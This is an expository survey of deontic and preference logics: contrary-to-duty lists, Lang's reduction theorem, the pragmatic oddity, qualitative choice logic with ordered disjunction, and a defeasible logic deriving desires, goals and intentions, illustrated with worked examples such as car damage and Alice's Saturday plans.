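A ⊗ B ⊗ A ⊗ C ≡ A ⊗ B ⊗ C

The upper line is associativity, which makes brackets unnecessary. The lower line is an example of deleting later repetitions. We reach the repeated A only if A has already failed, so it cannot help, and we go straight to C.

Lists arise from separate norms by an introduction rule. If we write a norm as "conditions ⇒ duty", its simplest form is:

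from Γ ⇒ A and Δ, ¬A ⇒ B, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ A ⊗ B

Γ and Δ stand for any further conditions. If one norm requires A, and another requires B when A fails, then B becomes the repair for A. The same rule extends a list that already exists:

from Γ ⇒ A ⊗ B and Δ, ¬A, ¬B ⇒ C, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ A ⊗ B ⊗ C

The rule about car damage shows how this works. We start with three norms:

drive ⇒ no damage

drive, damage ⇒ compensate

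drive, damage, no compensation ⇒ foreclosure

Damage is the failure of "no damage", so the introduction rule merges the ban with the duty to compensate:

drive ⇒ no damage ⊗ compensate

The norm about foreclosure applies when both of these items have failed, so it goes at the end:

drive ⇒ no damage ⊗ compensate ⊗ foreclosure

We could instead have merged compensation with foreclosure first and then attached both to the ban. By associativity, the result is the same list.

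The merged norm contains everything in the original three, so we can now discard them. Governatori and Rotolo show that merging should be finished before any norm is discarded, because a norm that looks redundant may still be needed to build another list. If two norms attach different repairs to the same violation, the rule produces two lists, and the offender has to satisfy both. If the repairs contradict each other, an elimination rule removes both repairs but keeps the primary duty.

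For Jones, the duty to go merges with the duty not to tell if he stays:

⇒ g ⊗ ¬t

g ⇒ t

Since he stays at home, the norm about telling if he goes does not apply, and no rule of the system combines that norm with the duty to go. He repairs his violation of the duty to go by saying nothing, but if he tells them he is coming, he violates both that duty and its fallback. We can therefore derive in the system that he ought not to tell them, which the ranking of worlds would not allow us to detach.

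But "repair" is an odd word for what Jones does, because his silence only avoids making things worse and his neighbours still get no help. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian must call an ambulance, but the call doesn't make up for the speeding. The introduction rule turns any duty triggered by a violation into a repair, whether or not it makes up for the violation.

### Why the order matters

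A ⊗ B resembles "A or B" because each is satisfied when at least one of its items holds. Governatori and Rotolo approximate it as "A, or if not A then B", which is equivalent to "A or B" in ordinary logic. The two differ when we grade the situations that satisfy them. A situation is ideal with respect to a norm if it fulfils the primary duty or if the norm does not apply. It is sub-ideal if the primary duty fails but a repair on the list succeeds, and non-ideal if every item fails.

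| What happens when someone drives | Grade |
|---|---|
| no damage | ideal |
| damage, then compensation | sub-ideal |
| damage and no compensation, then foreclosure | sub-ideal |
| damage, with neither compensation nor foreclosure | non-ideal |

Suppose we swap the first two duties in the list, so that drivers must pay compensation and, failing that, must cause no damage. The same situations still satisfy the list, but a driver who causes no damage and pays nobody is now sub-ideal, while one who hits a parked car and pays for it is ideal. A plain disjunction cannot express what is wrong with this ranking.

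The grades are coarse because compensation and foreclosure both count as sub-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adding a degree of violation like the one in qualitative choice logic, which scores a result by its position on the list.

Sometimes the order of repairs doesn't matter. In one example, John eats a cake meant for his mother's guests, and she tells him to buy another or apologise. The operator can't directly leave two repairs unranked, but a pair of lists can achieve the same effect. The first list requires him to buy a cake and, failing that, apologise. The second reverses the order, so under the two lists together, doing either is enough.

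Treating a repaired violation as a form of compliance can go too far. In this system, a code that both requires and forbids A contains a conflict. Adding a norm that requires B when A is not done removes the conflict, because a person can obey the ban on A and repair the other duty by doing B. She can now comply with the code, but it seems to me that she still has a complaint, because she has to do B to make up for obeying the ban.

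### What the operator adds

If a list merely tells us which duty applies at each stage, ordinary conditionals should be able to do the same work. Timo Lang examined this possibility. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, translates a three-item list as follows:

a ⊗ b ⊗ c becomes Oa ∧ (¬a → Ob) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → Oc)

In words, a is obligatory; if a fails, b is obligatory; and if both fail, c is obligatory. Each further item adds another conditional. Lang's running example is a city's parking rule, which translates to a ban on parking downtown at weekends and, if someone parks there then, an obligation to pay a fine.

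Lang proves that a formula in which lists occur only as assumptions is provable in the logic with lists exactly when its translation is provable in the underlying logic of O. These formulas cover the questions people usually ask about a legal rule, such as whether someone who parks downtown on a Saturday has to pay. The underlying logic is deliberately weak, treating logically equivalent duties alike and assuming little else, but the theorem still holds if we add principles about O, such as the ban on conflicting duties.

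One axiom of the logic is that if the items at the start of a list fail, the next item is obligatory. Applying this axiom at each position shows that every list implies its translation. For the rest of the proof, Lang takes an arbitrary proof in the logic with lists and shows that each step remains correct after translation. The theorem therefore holds for any set of axioms that includes the axiom above, as long as the translations of the others are provable. It fails for a version of the logic in which a ⊗ ¬a counts as a logical truth on the grounds that one of the two must happen. The translation of a ⊗ ¬a includes a duty to do a, which no logic should treat as a logical truth.

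The theorem also implies that deciding whether a formula that uses lists in this way is valid in Lang's basic system is coNP-complete, exactly as hard as deciding whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic is true in every case. No known method is fast on all formulas, but anyone who finds a counterexample can check it quickly. Lang knew of no earlier proof that any procedure could decide validity in these logics.

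The theorem does not cover conclusions that are themselves lists. It therefore leaves open when a set of duties justifies a list, and when one list implies another. Consider

a ⊗ ¬a and a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b

Both lists generate the same duties, because b would become obligatory only if a and ¬a both failed, which is impossible. In Lang's basic system the longer list implies the shorter one but not vice versa, so the system distinguishes lists that generate the same duties. Lang concludes that in this system no formula built from O and ordinary connectives is equivalent to a list in every respect. Which relations between lists a good logic should recognise remains an open question.

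The translation also brings back part of Chisholm's puzzle. These logics write a conditional norm as an ordinary if-then statement, which is true whenever its condition is false. "If Jones goes, he ought to tell them" therefore follows from the fact that he stays at home, so the four sentences are consistent but no longer independent. Governatori and Rotolo's 2006 system avoids this by treating norms as rules, which do not follow merely from their conditions being false.

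### Norms and the duties they generate

*Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) bases the case for a special operator on the difference between a norm and the duties that the norm generates. The case can't rest on the list of duties that the operator yields.

In the usual semantics, a thing is obligatory if it holds in all acceptable worlds and permitted if it holds in at least one. This creates a difficulty when a driver causes damage and pays for it. She has, in a sense, complied with the law, so the world in which she does this should count as acceptable. But then causing damage is permitted, because it happens in an acceptable world, even though she had to pay only because it was forbidden. A ranking such as Hansson's avoids this problem because only the best worlds determine what is permitted. However, it does not mark how far down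 the ranking a world can be and still count as compliant.

In sequence semantics, a duty exists only if a norm generates it. Each proposition corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true. Each world has a collection of propositions that are obligatory there and a collection of sequences of propositions, which represent the norms in force. A list a ⊗ b is true at a world if the sequence "a, then b" is in that world's collection of norms.

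Further conditions link the collection of sequences to the collection of duties. If "a, then b" is a norm at a world, then a must be among the duties there. If a is also false at that world, b must be among the duties too. No condition requires the converse, so a duty to do a and a conditional duty to do b do not together imply a norm in which b makes up for a. This explains why Lang could not find an equivalent translation. Still, the simpler semantics with only the collection of duties is enough for the questions his theorem covers.

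Governatori and colleagues compare the list a ⊗ b with two separate norms, one requiring a and the other requiring b. If a fails and b holds, then under either formulation both a and b are obligatory and the person has violated a. Doing b compensates for that violation under the list, but not under the separate norms, where b was required anyway.

Lang's translation partly distinguishes these cases, because it makes b obligatory only if a fails. But it cannot express that b compensates for the failure of a. Suppose two cities forbid parking downtown and charge drivers who do it. In the first, paying clears the violation. In the second, the payment covers the cost of an inspection, and the violation stays on the driver's record. Drivers in the two cities have the same duties in every circumstance, but only the first city's rule is an ordered list of fallbacks, because only there does paying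 compensate for the violation.

The two approaches differ over the introduction rule. The 2006 system includes it, so any duty that applies after a violation automatically becomes compensation for that violation, and the two cities have the same law. Under the later sequence semantics, which omits the rule, the lawmaker must specify which duties compensate for which violations. I think this makes sequence semantics more faithful to law, although it loses the attractive derivation of the car-damage rule from its parts.

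A theory must also specify when an agent moves to the next item on a list. Suppose a clerk must give a patient's records to the police or else explain her refusal in writing, while a privacy rule requires her not to hand them over or else to notify the patient. If the police rule prevails and she hands the records over, whether she must notify the patient depends on the axiom used. Under one axiom she must, because she has not done what the privacy rule required. A stricter axiom requires an actual violation, so she need not notify the patient, because the police rule overrode the privacy rule and she never violated a duty under it. Governatori and colleagues set out both axioms without choosing between them.

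### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

A list has another awkward consequence, because the primary duty still holds after a violation. Suppose someone must keep a promise and, failing that, must apologise. If she breaks the promise, she still ought to keep it, and she also ought to apologise. Many logics let us combine two duties into one, so she ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, which no sensible person would tell her to do. Prakken and Sergot identified this problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

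The logic of ranked worlds avoids it by keeping the two duties in separate contexts. She ought to keep the promise in the best worlds overall, and she ought to apologise in the best of the worlds where she breaks it. There is no world in which she ought to do both. Once she has broken the promise, her only remaining duty is to apologise.

The simplest response for a logic of lists is to drop the principle that combines duties. Lang's underlying logic does not contain it, so the odd conclusion does not follow there. But the principle is often useful. If I ought to feed my neighbour's cat and ought to water her plants, I ought to do both, and it would be strange if a logic could not derive that.

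Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, instead restrict the principle so that two duties combine only when each is independent of the violation of the other. The duties to feed the cat and water the plants combine because neither arises from neglecting the other. The duty to apologise arises only because the promise was broken, so it does not combine with the duty to keep the promise. If the person also owed an apology for turning up late, that duty would not depend on the broken promise, so she could have a joint duty to keep her promise and apologise for her lateness.

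Applying this test requires knowing why a duty holds. The 2019 model uses defeasible logic, in which a proof sets out the rules that support a conclusion, so it can check whether the support for one duty includes the violation of another. But the model searched for proofs backwards from the conclusion, which left some steps undetermined. In *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022) replaced that search with a construction that works upwards from the facts and rules, which removes the indeterminacy and makes it possible to establish how hard the problem is to compute. They also insist that a solution should be part of a general treatment of contrary-to-duty rules rather than just block this one example.

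The repair suits lists better than giving up the combination of duties. It still requires a person who has broken a promise to keep it, even when it is too late. This is reasonable for a legal record, since someone has to establish what she violated, but less helpful for someone deciding what to do next.

### From duties to an agent's own second choices

Governatori and colleagues also use ordered lists for permissions, so the items need not be duties. A permission cannot be violated, so a person instead moves to the next item when another norm forbids the current one. The ordering is therefore separate from what triggers the move.

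*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* uses this freedom to rank what an agent wants. With ⊙ in place of ⊗, Alice's Saturday becomes:

visit John ⊙ visit her parents ⊙ watch a film

Alice's visit to her parents does not repair anything, because she wronged nobody by failing to see John. Repeated items can be deleted here, as they could for duties, since listing John again after the film would not make him available. Reversing the list would also change what Alice wants most, even though she would find the same three afternoons acceptable.

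As with duties, the first item in a list of preferences still holds when a fallback applies. For duties, this led to the strange demand to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it. This isn't a problem for preferences, because Alice can still want to see John without intending to.

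## Ordered disjunction: scoring results by how far down the list they fall

A list written with ⊗ determines which duty applies after each failure. Another way to formalise "a, or failing that b" is to score each complete state of affairs by how far down the list it falls. *Qualitative choice logic* (Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre, 2004) does this by adding one connective, ordered disjunction, to propositional logic. A × B means that A should hold if possible, and otherwise at least B should hold.

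Brewka, in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction*, gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She would most like to walk to the venue, her second choice is transport provided by the hotel, and her third is public transport:

walk × hotel transport × public transport

If we add a description of the available hotels and require her to pick one, we can derive which hotel does best on this list. If several tie for best, we can derive only that she should book one of them.

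### Degrees of satisfaction

A world satisfies a list of simple statements to degree k if the k-th item is the first true there. Lower degrees are better, and Brewka describes them as measuring disappointment. On Alice's Saturday list, a world where she visits John has degree 1, one where she only visits her parents has degree 2, and one where she only watches the film has degree 3. A world where she does none of these fails the list and has degree ∞. Items after the first true one make no difference, so seeing both John and her parents is no better than seeing John alone.

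Items can also be complex, and the full definition therefore covers every connective. Bernreiter, Maly and Woltran (2021), in *Choice Logics and Their Computational Properties*, first give each formula an "optionality", the largest finite degree it can have. Simple statements and negations have optionality 1. F ∧ G and F ∨ G take the larger of the optionalities of F and G, while F × G takes their sum. The degree of a formula in a given world is then as follows:

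- A simple statement has degree 1 if it is true and ∞ if it is false.
- ¬F has degree 1 if F has degree ∞, and degree ∞ otherwise.
- F ∧ G has the larger of the degrees of F and G.
- F ∨ G has the smaller of the two.
- F × G has the degree of F if that is finite. If not, it has the degree of G plus the optionality of F.

The preferred models of a formula are the worlds that satisfy it to the lowest degree any world can reach.

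Because of optionality, the placement of brackets doesn't affect the score. For example, if Alice only watches the film, (John × parents) × film scores 3, because the part in brackets fails and has optionality 2, and the film has degree 1. If failing the first part added only one point, the film would score 2, the same as visiting her parents.

Lists can be combined with firm requirements. Alice's parents live close to John, so she might like best of all to see everyone:

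(John ∧ parents) × John × parents

If she has time for only one visit, no world reaches degree 1. The preferred models are then the worlds where she sees John, which have degree 2.

### Several lists at once

Suppose Alice has to see her dentist and meet a colleague, and would rather do each on Monday than on Tuesday:

dentist Monday × dentist Tuesday

colleague Monday × colleague Tuesday

On Monday she has time for only one appointment, but on Tuesday she has time for both. She will keep each appointment once, so there are three possible results.

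| Result | Degree on dentist list | Degree on colleague list |
|---|---|---|
| dentist Monday, colleague Tuesday | 1 | 2 |
| colleague Monday, dentist Tuesday | 2 | 1 |
| both on Tuesday | 2 | 2 |

If we join the lists with ∧, only the worse of the two degrees counts, so all three results score 2. Leaving both appointments until Tuesday is then as good as any other plan, although it wastes the free time on Monday.

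Lehtonen, Niskanen and Järvisalo, in *SAT-Based Approaches to Reasoning in Choice Logics*, call this the minmax comparison and describe two alternatives from the 2004 work. Under the lexicographic comparison, the result that satisfies more lists to degree 1 wins. Ties are broken by the count at degree 2, and so on. Under the inclusion comparison, one result beats another if it satisfies to degree 1 every list that the other does, and at least one more. If both satisfy the same lists to degree 1, the same test applies at degree 2, and so on.

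Either alternative rules out leaving both appointments until Tuesday, but neither determines which one Alice should keep on Monday. The two remaining results tie under counting. They are unranked under inclusion, because each satisfies to degree 1 a list that the other does not. A CP-net also leaves this kind of pair unranked. In this logic, a conclusion is whatever holds in every preferred model, so Alice can conclude that one appointment will be on Monday but not which one. She can still simply choose one, as Bratman's agents do, but the lists give her no reason to prefer either.

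### Logic programs with ordered disjunction

Brewka carried the connective over to answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem with rules and a solver computes the answer sets, the sets of statements that the rules support. In such a program, "not hot" means that nothing supports the claim that it is hot, whereas "¬hot" means that it is definitely not hot. Brewka allows ordered disjunction in the conclusions of rules. His example concerns someone with a free afternoon:

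cinema × beach ← not hot

beach × cinema ← hot

hot ← summer, not ¬hot

¬beach ← rain

The arrow points from a rule's conditions to its conclusion. Without further information, the preferred answer set contains the cinema. If we add that it is summer, the third rule gives "hot" by default, and the preferred answer set contains the beach instead. If we also add that this day is not hot, it contains the cinema again. On a rainy summer day, without the information that it is not hot, the second rule still ranks the beach first, but the fourth excludes it, so the person goes to the cinema and satisfies the second rule only to degree 2. A rule whose conditions fail counts as satisfied to degree 1.

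Each rule has one option for each item in its list. The option for the k-th item is an ordinary rule that concludes that item if the original rule's conditions hold and nothing supports any earlier item. Choosing one option for every rule gives an ordinary program, and the candidate answer sets are the consistent answer sets of any such program.

Brewka could not reuse the standard treatment of "or", which keeps answer sets as small as possible. Given the facts A × B × C and B × D, the best result makes A and B true, because it gives both lists their first item. But B alone satisfies both lists, so the standard treatment would exclude the set containing both A and B.

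Comparing the candidates by adding up their degrees would assume that a step down one list matters as much as a step down another, which Brewka did not want to assume in general. He also found the lexicographic comparison too dependent on how someone writes the rules. For instance, a preference written twice in different words counts twice. His 2002 paper therefore uses inclusion. *A Logical Charaterisation of Ordered Disjunction* (2010) defines three comparisons for these programs: inclusion, cardinality (the lexicographic count applied to rules), and Pareto dominance. One answer set Pareto-dominates another if it satisfies at least one rule to a better degree and no rule to a worse one.

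If one answer set Pareto-dominates another, it also wins by inclusion. At the best degree where the two differ, the dominant set satisfies every rule that the other does, and at least one more. It then wins by cardinality too, because it satisfies more rules at that degree. The three comparisons therefore never rank two answer sets in opposite orders, but Pareto dominance leaves the most pairs unranked.

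To see cardinality and Pareto dominance come apart, suppose that Alice would rather have lunch with her colleague than alone, and that this is possible only if they meet on Monday. This adds a third list:

lunch together × lunch alone

Seeing the dentist on Monday now gives degrees 1, 2 and 2, while meeting the colleague on Monday gives 2, 1 and 1. Under cardinality, Alice should meet her colleague, because two lists get their first item instead of one. Pareto dominance leaves the results unranked, because meeting the colleague does worse on the dentist list. If Alice has a bad toothache, two small pleasures shouldn't outweigh treating it, but the lists don't record their relative importance. Cardinality gives them all equal weight, while Pareto dominance assumes nothing about their weights and so doesn't settle which option she should choose.

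### What the best answer set leaves out

Brewka also works through an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has put five fresh eggs into an omelette, and a sixth egg may be rotten. He can add it directly, break it into a cup first to check it, or throw it away. He would rather not wash a cup, and he prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one and a five-egg one to none:

no washing × washing

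six eggs × five eggs × no omelette

Three actions and two possible states of the egg give six answer sets. In the best one, the cook adds a fresh egg directly and has no cup to wash. Choosing an action because it appears in the best answer set would be wishful thinking, since the cook doesn't control whether the egg is fresh. Brewka therefore separates the agent's decisions from what it can't control, and adds a rule for dealing with risk. A pessimist who compares the worst result of each action would throw the egg away.

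Brewka also considers numerical penalties of 1 for washing a cup, 5 for a five-egg omelette and 50 for no omelette. Averaged over the two states of the egg, the penalty is 25 for adding it directly, 5 for throwing it away and 3.5 for using the cup. Using the cup now ranks best, but only because of numbers that the ordered lists did not contain.

The example also shows a weakness in the inclusion comparison. Suppose the egg is rotten. If the cook added it directly, he has no omelette and no washing-up, which gives degrees 3 and 1 on the omelette and washing lists. If he used the cup, he has a five-egg omelette and a cup to wash, which gives 2 and 2. Brewka calls these results incomparable and says the ruined omelette seems far less desirable. But by his own definition the ruined omelette is better, because it satisfies one list to degree 1 and the other result satisfies neither to degree 1.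 Only Pareto dominance leaves the two unranked. Under inclusion, a first place on one list can outweigh any loss further down another, which is risky if the lower items are much worse.

### Negation and repeated items

In qualitative choice logic, negating a list erases its order. Freiman and Bernreiter (2022), in *Truth and Preferences*, use the example of someone who wants almond or banana ice cream, preferably almond, written "almond × banana". The negation of this means only that she wants neither. Negating it again gives "almond or banana" with no preference, although two negations normally cancel out.

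Benferhat and Sedki (2007), in *A Revised Qualitative Choice Logic for Handling Prioritized Preferences*, had already pointed out the logic's difficulties with negated preferences. They later proposed prioritized qualitative choice logic (PQCL), in which the negation of "almond × banana" is "no almond × no banana", so double negations cancel out. But someone who gets only almond then satisfies both the list and its negation.

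Freiman and Bernreiter's solution adapts a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised for ordinary logic. A proponent defends a formula against an opponent. The proponent chooses which side of an "or" to continue with, the opponent chooses at an "and", and the players swap roles at a negation. The proponent wins if the game reaches a simple statement that is true. Freiman and Bernreiter let the proponent choose at × as well, but with a preference for the left side. They prove that the best result the player who starts as proponent can guarantee equals the formula's degree in qualitative choice logic, provided that preferences disappear at a negation.

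They then remove that condition. In the resulting game-induced choice logic (GCL), the players swap preferences as well as roles, and failures also have degrees. A formula holds if its degree is positive and fails if its degree is negative. Among failures, −2 is less bad than −1.

| What she gets | almond × banana | Its negation, original logic | Its negation, PQCL | Its negation, GCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
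| neither | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| banana only | 2 | ∞ | 1 | −2 |
| almond only | 1 | ∞ | 2 | −1 |
| both | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | −1 |

The first column of numbers gives degrees in the original logic. In GCL, only getting neither satisfies the negated list. Getting banana violates it less badly than getting almond, because negation also reverses the preference. Negating a formula twice restores it, and no world satisfies both a formula and its negation. In *Validity in Choice Logics*, Freiman and Bernreiter extend the game approach to a proof system in which proofs have degrees, and show how to extract preferred models from proofs.

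Repeated items cause a different difficulty. In a ⊗ list, we can delete later repetitions. In qualitative choice logic, a × a has the same degree as a in every world, but its optionality is 2 instead of 1, so anything placed after it drops by one degree. Bernreiter and colleagues show this with the formula (a × b) ∨ (c × d). If a and c are both false, b and d tie at degree 2. If we replace a with a × a, b falls to degree 3 and ranks below d, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

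An impossible item near the top of a list has the same effect. Adding an unattainable first choice to one list makes its real options look worse compared with those on other lists. This affects minmax, cardinality and inclusion, which all compare positions across lists. Pareto dominance only compares positions on the same list, so the added item does not affect it.

### Other connectives and the cost of computing

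Bernreiter and colleagues treat qualitative choice logic as one member of a family of choice logics, each defined by how its connectives calculate optionality and degree. In conjunctive choice logic, the first item must hold, and it is better if the second holds too. This would suit Alice if she had to visit her parents and wanted to see John on the same trip. In their lexicographic choice logic, having both items is best, having only the first comes next, and having only the second is last. Unlike ordered disjunction, it ranks seeing both her parents and John above seeing only her parents. It can also make much finer distinctions, because a list of n items has 2ⁿ − 1 finite degrees instead of n.

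This affects how much computation is needed. Working out the degree of a given formula in a given world is easy. Deciding whether any world reaches degree k or better is NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a formula of ordinary logic can be true. To find the best degree, a program can repeatedly halve the range of possible degrees, running this test each time. With ordered disjunction, the range is no larger than the number of items in the formula, so the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of items. In lexicographic choice logic, the range may be exponential in the number of items, and the program may need about as many tests as there are items.

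The formal results match this difference. Bernreiter and colleagues prove that deciding whether some preferred model makes a given statement true is Θ₂P-complete for qualitative choice logic and Δ₂P-complete for lexicographic choice logic. A program that got instant answers to NP questions could solve any problem in either class in polynomial time, but for Θ₂P it could ask only logarithmically many questions.

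When there are several lists, how hard the problem is also depends on how we compare results. According to Lehtonen and colleagues, deciding what follows from a set of lists is Θ₂P-complete under minmax, Δ₂P-complete under the lexicographic comparison and Π₂P-complete under inclusion. Inclusion is probably the hardest of the three. There may be no single best score to search for, because many preferred models can be unranked against one another.

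Lehtonen and colleagues nevertheless obtained practical algorithms by translating the lists into maximum satisfiability, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy some conditions and break as few of the others as possible. For every part of a formula, their translation includes variables that record whether that part's degree is at least 1, at least 2 and so on. For a single formula, the smallest number of conditions the solver can break equals the best degree. In their tests, this method scaled significantly better than an earlier translation into answer set programming.

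Brewka describes a prototype for logic programs that alternates between two programs. The first generates an answer set, and the second searches for a better one. Any better set becomes the new candidate, and the search stops when no improvement exists. Changing how answer sets are compared only requires changing the second program. Brewka, Delgrande, Romero and colleagues describe a more general system, asprin, in which users can implement existing preference languages. In *Towards Logic Programs with Ordered and Unordered Disjunction*, Kärger, Lopes and colleagues (2008) let programmers leave some options in a list unranked, which ordered disjunction alone does not allow.

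### Ranking results and activating duties

Suppose we write the rule about car damage with × instead of ⊗:

no damage × compensate × foreclosure

If a driver has already caused damage, the best remaining worlds have degree 2, and she pays compensation in all of them, so we can conclude that she pays. But this conclusion describes only the best available result. We can't tell from it that she has violated a duty that still holds. With ⊗, we can derive both the ban on damage, which she has violated, and the duty to compensate, which is now in force.

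The two approaches also differ when every item fails. If the driver neither pays nor faces foreclosure, her situation is non-ideal under the ⊗ list, and we can still say which duties she violated. With ×, no world that fits the facts satisfies the list, so there are no preferred models. Every statement then holds trivially, and the logic gives no guidance. An agent that might exhaust its options would have to add a last item for that case.

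In return, × lets us evaluate combinations. Whether Alice moves to the second item on her dentist list depends on what happens with her colleague list, and × ranks each pair of appointments as a whole. A ⊗ or ⊙ list determines only which of its own items is active now. Before Alice has booked anything, both Monday appointments are first on their lists, so she needs something beyond the lists to resolve the clash.

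## Deriving desires, goals and intentions from one ranked list

A fallback list does not show which of its items are out of reach or how to resolve a clash with another list. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2016), Governatori and colleagues deal with both problems by placing the lists in a defeasible logic, together with facts, norms and priorities between rules. Earlier logics of this family, including some of their own, had a separate kind of rule for each attitude, such as goals or intentions. The 2016 logic uses a single kind of rule to produce desires, goals, intentions and social intentions, which differ in the tests that an item on the list has to pass.

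### Facts, rules and modes

A theory in this logic consists of a set of facts, a set of rules and a superiority relation, written >. Facts are statements that the agent treats as beyond dispute, such as that today is Saturday. The rules are all defeasible, and the arrow shows which kind each one is:

John away ⇒ ¬visit John

John under home confinement, third week ⇒O ¬visit John

Saturday ⇒U visit John ⊙ visit parents ⊙ watch film

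The rule about John being away is a belief rule, which describes how the world works. The confinement rule is an obligation rule that bans visits. The Saturday rule is an outcome rule, which ranks what Alice finds acceptable that day. Obligation and outcome rules can end in a list, but a belief rule has a single conclusion because it does not rank alternatives.

Every conclusion has a mode, marked by a prefix: O for duties, D for desires, G for goals, I for intentions and SI for social intentions. Beliefs have no prefix. "O¬visit John" means Alice has a duty not to visit John, and "I visit parents" means she intends to visit her parents. Modes can also appear in the conditions of a rule, so a rule might apply only if Alice intends to visit her parents. A condition without a prefix must be something she believes.

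### Proof and refutation

The expression +∂X q means the theory proves q in mode X, and −∂X q means it refutes q in that mode. A proof is a finite sequence of such results, each following from the facts, the rules and the results before it.

To refute a statement, we have to show that every way of proving it fails. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose the only rule about films makes seeing one an acceptable outcome if Alice already desires to see one. We could prove this desire only if we had already proved it, and the same is true of refuting it. The search for an intention moves past an item in a list only after refuting it, so failing to prove the item is not enough.

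### Using beliefs to extend other attitudes

If Alice visits John, she usually brings him a box of chocolates. Governatori and colleagues write this as a belief rule:

visit John ⇒ chocolates

Alice desires to visit John, so it is natural to conclude that she also desires to bring chocolates. The relation Convert allows this inference. Convert(X, Y) means that rules of mode X can also produce conclusions of mode Y. In the 2016 logic, only belief rules convert, and they convert to every other mode. Wanting something, or having a duty to do it, therefore never changes what the agent believes.

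All the conditions of a converted rule must hold in the same mode. Suppose b and c together lead to d. If Alice believes b but only has a duty to do c, nothing follows about d. If she has a duty to do b as well, she has a duty to do d.

A rule can convert only if it has at least one condition and none of its conditions mentions an attitude. If rules without conditions could convert, an agent with an unconditional rule that it is raining would also desire and intend rain.

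Conversion also explains how the son in the anniversary example gets the goal of going to Italy. His outcome rule favours only going to Rome, but a belief rule that going to Rome means going to Italy converts his goal about Rome into one about Italy. The stated priority is between this belief rule and his rule against Italy in August.

### Letting one mode prevail over another

Conflict(X, Y) means that modes X and Y can clash and that X then prevails. The 2016 logic has three such pairs:

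- Conflict(B, I): beliefs prevail over intentions.
- Conflict(B, SI): beliefs prevail over social intentions.
- Conflict(O, SI): obligations prevail over social intentions.

Governatori and colleagues call agents with the first two properties realistic and agents with the third social. No mode prevails over desires or goals, so Alice can have the goal of visiting John even if she knows that he is away or that the law bars her from seeing him.

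Superiority and Conflict are both priorities. Superiority holds between two particular rules, and the designer has to state each case, whereas Conflict applies to every clash between the two modes.

### Reaching an item on a list

An item can become a goal or an intention only after the agent reaches it. The paper calls a rule applicable at an item, in a given mode, if the rule's conditions hold and every earlier item on the rule's list meets a further requirement. In the table, c stands for any earlier item and ¬c for its opposite.

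| Mode | Requirement on every earlier item c | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | c is a duty, and the theory refutes the belief that c holds | +∂O c and −∂c |
| Desire | none | |
| Goal | ¬c holds in a mode that prevails over goals, and c is not a goal | +∂Y ¬c for some Y with Conflict(Y, G), and −∂G c |
| Intention | the agent believes ¬c, and c is not an intention | +∂¬c and −∂I c |
| Social intention | the agent believes ¬c or has a duty to bring about ¬c, and c is not a social intention | +∂¬c or +∂O ¬c, and −∂SI c |

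Every item on an active outcome list is a candidate for a desire. Visiting her parents can become Alice's intention only if she believes that she will not visit John. It can become a social intention if she believes this or if visiting him is forbidden. The goal row's condition for moving past an item can never be met, because no mode prevails over goals. Only the first item on a list can therefore be a goal, which disagrees with one of the paper's own examples.

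A converted belief rule has only one item, so it is applicable in the new mode as soon as its conditions hold in that mode. A rule is discarded at an item if we can show that it is not applicable there.

### Attack and counterattack

Reaching an item is not enough, because other rules may support the opposite. If q is not already a fact in mode X, proving it in any mode except desire takes three steps:

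1. Check that the facts do not rule q out. They must not contain ¬Xq, or ¬q in mode X or in a mode that prevails over X.
2. Find a rule r that is applicable for q in mode X.
3. Answer every rule s that supports ¬q. Either s is discarded in mode X and in every mode that prevails over X, or some applicable rule t for q defeats it. The rule t defeats s if t > s or if the mode of t prevails over the mode of s.

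The rule t that counters the attack can differ from the rule r that began the proof. Suppose Alice has one outcome rule in favour of visiting John and a stronger one against it, because she is tired. She has also promised to visit him, and an obligation rule requires her to keep the promise. The stronger outcome rule attacks the proposed visit, but the obligation rule defeats this attack because obligations prevail over social intentions. Visiting John therefore becomes her social intention. It does not become an ordinary intention, because obligations have no priority over ordinary intentions.

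The promise alone would not have produced a social intention, because the proof has to start from an outcome rule or a converted belief rule. A duty that matches nothing the agent wants therefore does not produce a social intention.

In an appendix, Governatori and colleagues list 22 combinations of r, s and t that prove a social intention. One uses a belief rule converted into an obligation. Suppose a nurse wants to enter a house, but a quarantine rule forbids it. She has a duty to treat a patient inside, and treating him means entering. If the rule linking treatment to entry is stronger than the quarantine rule, entering the house is her social intention.

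Beliefs can counterattack too, with the awkward result that an agent can intend side effects. Suppose Alice intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings hurt. The belief rule converts, so she intends the pain unless another rule opposes it. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, she can intend the filling without intending the pain. Governatori and colleagues argue that superiority and Conflict prevent agents from intending every expected side effect, but accept that the dental patient intends some pain as a means to an end.

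While Alice only intends to have the filling, an outcome rule against pain keeps the pain from becoming an intention. If she also comes to believe that she will have the filling, the belief rule supports the pain as a belief. Beliefs prevail over intentions, so this counterattack defeats her rule against pain, however strong that rule is, and the pain becomes an intention.

### Sceptical goals and credulous desires

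The test for desires is simpler. An applicable rule for q makes q a desire unless a stronger rule for ¬q also applies or the facts contain ¬Dq.

To see the difference, suppose John is at home but sick. Governatori and colleagues give Alice a second outcome rule for this case:

John sick ⇒U ¬visit John ⊙ short visit

Alice would rather not visit a sick friend, but if she does, the visit should be short. The Saturday rule still ranks visiting John first. If neither rule is stronger, she desires both to visit him and not to visit him. Neither desire becomes a goal or an intention, because each rule attacks the other and nothing counters either attack.

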